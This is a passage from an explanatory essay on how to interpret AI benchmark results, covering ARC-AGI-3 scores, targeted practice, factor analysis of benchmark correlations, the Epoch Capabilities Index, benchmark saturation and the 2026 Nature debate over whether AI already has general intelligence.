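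The size of the gap between the two benchmarks is hard to interpret because they use different games and scoring. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so halving wasted effort can quadruple a score. A model that improved equally on both sets of games could therefore show a much bigger gain on ARC-AGI-3. The dip on the unfamiliar game would be more worrying if it appeared across twenty such games.

A few other private tests suggest real improvement. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a homemade ten-room adventure whose hardest puzzle was a rotating room, and Opus 5 was the first model to solve it. The result comes from one game, and the model ran in the game creator's own harness.

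Both explanations are probably partly right. In the simple model of a leaderboard gain, part of the gain is real and part is specific to the test, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Witness alone can separate the two parts. Targeted practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Astra nearly reached the maximum score on private games designed to differ from anything published. Still, practice on a thousand invented games could teach habits that help with almost any small grid game, such as testing each key once and watching for a counter. Those habits would be a real skill, but they might not help outside such games.

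ARC Prize could get better evidence by asking a developer for two versions of a model, one trained with such games and one without, and testing both. It could also give every model the same practice beforehand, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for school mathematics. Another option is to conceal the format as well as the tasks. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* partly does this by using a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI refuses to name, which makes it harder for developers to prepare.

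A smaller concern is that the semi-private games may have leaked. ARC Prize acknowledges some risk of this because companies' models have received the games during testing since March. It could check by running a frontier model on the 55 fully private games, if a developer agreed to hand over the model.

### A moving target

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Kamradt wrote that the foundation had said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence, and he called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike most of what people learn to do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may look back on Astra as the point when general intelligence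 arrived.

A sceptic of ARC Prize would see this as moving the goalposts. The foundation has presented three tests that machines failed at the time, and each time machines passed one, it has said that something is still missing. In its March paper, it describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target".

Replacing a beaten test is not unfair in itself, since a saturated benchmark can no longer rank AI systems. ARC-AGI-2 was also already planned when o3's record was announced. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which announced the record, said that the next version would arrive the following year and would be easy for people but harder for AI. Chollet's definition of intelligence has not changed since 2019, and the move from grids to games follows from that definition, because people learn most skills by trying things rather than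 from worked examples.

ARC Prize has also given models credit when they pass its tests. Chollet said that everyone needed to revise their view of AI after o3, and the foundation now treats that result as the beginning of real reasoning in language models. When it revised ARC-AGI-3's rules, it accepted OpenAI's general-purpose settings, which helped Astra. Its willingness to make the test easier to pass suggests that it isn't determined to protect a conclusion.

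The objection is stronger against ARC Prize's use of low scores. ARC Prize builds each new benchmark from tasks that people can do and current models can't, much as SuperGLUE's designers dropped tasks that BERT already did well. The first scores are therefore certain to be low. In March, The Decoder reported the creators' claim that scores below 1% showed how far AI was from human adaptability, but those scores mostly reflected which tasks the designers had chosen. Readers could not tell from them that a model would match the human baseline within six months.

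Chollet argued in March that any general intelligence would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, since ordinary people can. On that view, passing is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Yet if failing was evidence against general intelligence, passing is at least some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a narrower system was to pass. Suppose someone gave a model a 10% chance of being generally intelligent before the test, and thought that a general system would certainly pass. If a narrow system had a 20% chance of passing, the result should raise their estimate to about 36%. If a narrow system with enough practice had an 80% chance, it should rise to only about 12%. The significance of Astra's score therefore depends on how much targeted training could help a narrow system pass.

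In December 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This makes ARC Prize's position testable, though the test is slow and depends on the ingenuity of the people designing the tasks. Each version of ARC has lasted less time than the one before, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find, at least among puzzles that fit on a screen. But developers now prepare for each new ARC test as soon as they know its format, which may explain part of the trend.

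## Many benchmarks combined: the common factor and the claim of general intelligence

Most benchmarks have some weakness that lets scores rise without a matching improvement in the ability being tested. One argument for looking at many benchmarks together is that their weaknesses differ. A model may have memorised some software repairs or practised grid puzzles, but if its scores in science, law, programming and mathematics all rise together, something general has presumably improved.

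Averaging over many tests increases the share of a gain that we can expect to be real. In the earlier bell-curve model, a four-point gain on one test contains two real points on average if the real part *R* and the test-specific part *T* vary equally. If an AI system instead gains an average of four points over twelve tests, with the same real gain on each and independent test-specific parts, averaging cuts the variance of *T* to a twelfth. The expected real gain is then 4/(1 + 1/12), or about 3.7 points.

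But the test-specific parts may not be independent, because developers can practise for many tests at once and many tests share a format. If half the variance of *T* comes from causes that affect all twelve tests, averaging the scores doesn't reduce that half. The expected real gain is then 4/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 2.6 points, and adding more tests of the same kind would hardly raise it. So the strength of the reply depends on why the scores rise together.

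### Three tests and one factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance on all of them. His work led to factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests.

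Suppose 100 models take tests in mathematics, programming and science. Across the models, mathematics correlates with programming at 0.72 and with science at 0.63, and programming correlates with science at 0.56. If one factor *g* is responsible, each score (rescaled to have the same spread) is

score = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test

The loading is the test's correlation with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Calling the loadings *a* for mathematics, *b* for programming and *c* for science gives

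*ab* = 0.72, *ac* = 0.63, *bc* = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves *a*² = 0.81, so *a* is 0.9. The other loadings are then 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for science. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that is associated with the factor, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for programming and 49% for science.

This result can't confirm that there is only one factor, because three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution. Four tests would give six correlations but only four loadings, so the one-factor theory could fail. If it passed, researchers would know the tests had something in common but would still have to find out what it was.

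### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also describes each model by a single number. Its purpose is to compare models that took different tests, since old benchmarks saturate and developers stop reporting them. Anson Ho and colleagues developed the method in 2025 and used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* The formula is another S-shaped curve, like the ones behind Arena's ratings and METR's time horizons:

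expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, a middle model scores 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and a new model scores 95% on the hard one. Going from 50% to 95% on either benchmark takes a rise of about 2.9 in capability. The middle model is therefore 2.9 above the old one, and the new model is 5.9 above the old one after rounding, even though the old and new models never took the same test.

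Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give these values for leading models:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra continues at about that rate. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Astra's score of 167 does not mean that it is a third more capable than GPT-4.

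The index is useful for seeing whether progress has slowed, and so far it hasn't. It can't show that one general ability is behind the progress, because the formula assumes one number is enough to describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at everything else gets a number somewhere in between. The index also counts any gains from practising for the tests as capability.

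### Why the scores rise together

Scores on different tests are correlated even in studies that don't assume a single ability. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a strong general factor. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that the four narrower factors beneath the general one had no clear interpretation. The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), so size statistically accounts for about 36% of the variation in the factor.

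Anything that affects every test can produce a general factor. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Comparing children of the same age removes most of the correlation. Ryan Kearns (2026) made a similar adjustment for language models on a public leaderboard, where one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. He predicted each score from the model's scale and analysed what was left over. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu, so scale explains some of the correlation but far from all of it.

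Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date instead. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. Zhu's data covered 421 configurations, since one model can appear at several reasoning settings. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half the variation in that factor.

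Release date can explain much of the correlation between two tests without explaining all of it. If two tests correlate at 0.8 and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, the correlation among models released on the same date is (0.8 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.61. After Zhu adjusted every score for date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before running the analysis and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so we can't tell from these data how much of the factor is due to date.

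Some of what release date explains is real progress. Newer models are better at many things, just as ten-year-olds read better than six-year-olds. Adjusting for date removes this progress along with any gains from increased practice for the tests, and a leaderboard alone can't separate the two.

Zhu also tested in two ways whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval, measure something the other benchmarks don't. In one test, Zhu looked for a separate factor behind the four and found none under a rule fixed in advance. In the other, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the remaining eleven. The average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%.

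These results can both be right, because with only 96 configurations a second factor has to be large to pass the structural test, while the predictive test can detect a small improvement. The improvement wasn't specific to paid work, since three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. It reversed under prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. So one number captures most of the differences between models, and several probably capture a little more.

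A prediction based only on release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in the paid-work scores. Much of the information a buyer gets from a general index is therefore about which models are newer and larger. The separate scores are more useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

### Twelve names for one thing

The correlations also cast doubt on how varied a collection of tests is. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They dropped the benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems and analysed the remaining 48. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

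The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted held-out answers using either one ability estimate per model or a separate estimate for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the predictions by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks.

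A test's format sometimes affected how models ranked more than its subject did. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, even when they were meant to measure different things. A benchmark can also measure something other than what its label suggests. In one question from a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores.

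These results are consistent with one general ability, but they weaken the argument that high scores on many tests are evidence of general intelligence. Reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks may all measure much the same thing, so doing well on all three may show little more than doing well on one. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of overall ability, so two separate skills that both improved over the years could also look like one.

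The pattern may also be temporary. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% once models trained to reason at length arrived. Four benchmarks can't establish a second ability, but a drop of that size suggests that new training methods can change which skills are correlated.

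### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern of correlations could arise without any general ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the modern dispute over general intelligence to Thomson's disagreement with Spearman.

Thomson's idea works for the three tests in the earlier example. Suppose there are 10,000 small skills, and having one makes a model no more likely to have any other. The mathematics test draws on 8,100 of them at random, the programming test on 6,400 and the science test on 4,900. On average, the mathematics and programming tests have 5,184 skills in common. If a score is the number of relevant skills a model has, the correlation is the overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

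5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72

Mathematics and science share 3,969 skills, which gives a correlation of 0.63, and programming and science share 3,136, which gives 0.56. Factor analysis recovered loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from exactly these correlations, so nobody can tell from them whether the models differ in one ability or in thousands of unrelated skills.

The same result could arise in language models for another reason. Suppose developers buy separate training material for mathematics, programming and science, and the material for each subject doesn't help with the others. Developers with larger budgets would buy more of all three, so scores in the three subjects would correlate strongly across models. The common factor would then measure how much each developer had spent.

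Researchers can distinguish these explanations better by changing one model than by comparing many. If one ability is behind all the scores, improving it through mathematics training should also raise the other scores. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics improved other skills under reinforcement learning but damaged some of them under imitation, so skills that go together across models can move in opposite directions within one model.

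Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. It works on differences between models, so a test on which they all score zero contributes nothing. From 2020 to 2024, language models improved on dozens of benchmarks while hardly improving on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A factor analysis of the other benchmarks would have produced a strong general factor without showing that the models could not solve those puzzles.

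A machine could still be generally competent if Thomson's account is right. A model with 9,900 of the 10,000 skills would do well on nearly any test that draws on them, and it could do most kinds of work if the work draws on the same skills. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and measure generality directly, as average performance over a distribution of tasks. That avoids the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, but someone still has to choose the distribution, and as with GLUE, nobody knows how to take a fair sample of everything people do.

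### The quality of the tests being combined

A combined score also inherits the faults of its tests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. According to Zhu, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16% reported the uncertainty in their scores or used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark can be valid without evidence of its validity, but its users have to assume that it is.

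Many benchmarks have also stopped separating the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Their measure compares the gap between the top model and the fifth-ranked model with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = *e*^(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

A saturation value near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap, and 0.7 or more counts as high. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the uncertainty calculation uses only the square root of each benchmark's number of questions. On a 1,000-question test where the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%, this gives a saturation of about 0.85, while using all 1,000 questions would give about 0.005.

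That choice barely affects the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated, but it does affect the count of 29. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The measure also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models are stuck at 30% would count as saturated, even though it would still have plenty of room for progress by the usual definition.

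Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. Their explanation is that developers can adapt to a familiar format without seeing the questions, as they may have done with ARC's puzzles. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The result is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference, though it is still a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

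When a benchmark saturates, with every leading model scoring about 98%, the remaining differences may come from a few faulty questions. A combined index then ranks the leading models mostly by their scores on newer, harder tests, which developers have the most reason to prepare for.

### When one result supports the next

Getting from a set of scores to a claim of general intelligence takes several steps, and separate evidence for each step may not support the whole argument. Reynolds illustrates this with legal research. Suppose one study shows that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts, and another shows that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that has to find the texts itself. Both findings can be correct and the reviewed drafts can still be unreliable, because neither study measured how often the product misses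 an essential case. If that happens in 20% of its searches and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect.

Reynolds recommends checking five things when one result is supposed to support another: the system, the kinds of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. In the legal example, the first study tested a model and the second tested a product built around one. The cases and outcomes also differed.

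An argument can fail even when all five match. Suppose a high-scoring system makes 10 errors in 100 drafts and a low-scoring one makes 30, and reviewers catch 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. If that rate held for each system, one error would survive from the high scorer and three from the low scorer. But if the high scorer's errors are subtler, reviewers might catch only 7 of its 10 and 29 of the low scorer's 30. Three errors would then survive from the high scorer and one from the low scorer, so the system with the better benchmark score would produce worse final work.

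The inference from a general factor to general intelligence has similar gaps. The factor describes how a certain group of models differed on certain tests. To extend it to other tasks or later models, researchers need evidence from those tasks or models. More tests in the old format won't resolve doubts about how models handle long projects, unfamiliar tools or work with other people.

Results can legitimately build on one another. Researchers might show that benchmark scores predict success on real tasks across independently built systems, then that this success predicts finished work at several companies, and finally that both findings hold the following year. Reynolds writes that the conclusion would be "as broad as the composed path and no broader." A law firm could also skip the benchmark and test the product on its own cases. The firm would learn what it needs to know without settling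 whether the model is generally intelligent.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

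Chen and colleagues proposed judging machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence rather than by one decisive test. In the University of California's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is the Turing test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third, which few people reach either.

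Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that "general intelligence" has always meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of it. They point out that weak programs have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of untrained judges. This is a good objection to the lowest level of evidence, but it doesn't apply to the expert level.

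They have better evidence in a 2025 medical study by Gu and colleagues, where models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. We would distrust a doctor who gave the right diagnosis without looking at the scan, for the same reason we distrust the model that judged arguments without reading the claim. The finding doesn't show how widespread the problem is or whether newer models still have it.

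The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast that depends on assumptions about what AI can do. The low returns may reflect slow adoption or limits in other parts of the work, as when programmers wrote far more code without releasing much more software.

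Another of their arguments is that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has the processes behind general intelligence. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded on photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons understand what a person is. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) makes the related point that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did.

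Roitblat's example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of each and can't be covered. Both reach the right answer, but the person can also answer at once for a much larger board.

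The example also shows that behaviour can be informative. A larger board, with a time limit, would distinguish the two methods without anyone looking inside the program. Detours did the same for the taxi networks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' own evidence about mechanisms also comes from behaviour. They describe an experiment that gave models and people the same task under varied conditions. The two groups often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement and models tended to give confident answers.

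Roitblat also predicted that current models could not solve problems that require insight unless someone had already published the answer. The solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 are strong evidence against this prediction, though people still chose most of the problems.

### Evidence or definition?

Both sides can cite respectable definitions of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on Legg and Hutter's, which supports their demand for breadth and adaptability. But that definition concerns only what a system achieves, so it doesn't support their further demand that the system achieve it through the right internal process.

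They also rely on Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2025 defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their definition covers ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory, based on a theory that psychologists developed from human test results. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 about 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

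The low totals support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' conclusion, but the method is closer to what they criticise, since it grades models on a set list of tasks. It also adds up unlike abilities, so a model with full marks in nine areas and none for forming new memories would score 90%, though a person with that profile would need constant care. Reynolds adds that a theory based on how abilities vary among people can help choose test topics for machines, but doesn't show that machines' abilities are organised the same way.

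Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Imagine a model that solves doctoral-level problems in ten fields and converses sensibly about almost anything, but forgets each conversation when it ends and occasionally makes mistakes that no adult would. Chen and colleagues could call it generally intelligent because it has breadth and depth, and people have odd gaps too. Hendrycks and colleagues would not, because it lacks long-term memory. No experiment could settle this, because they disagree about which abilities the term requires. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same, and concludes that the question itself may be the larger problem.

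Other parts of the dispute are factual. Researchers can measure how far a model's accuracy falls when a familiar problem changes slightly, whether its confidence drops when evidence is missing, and how well it learns a task unlike anything it has practised. On the last of these, models have gone from almost complete failure to high scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games since February, perhaps partly through targeted practice. Anyone who counted the earlier failure as evidence against Chen and colleagues' view should count the later success as evidence for it.

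The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data and definitions, still disagree widely about how soon such systems will arrive.
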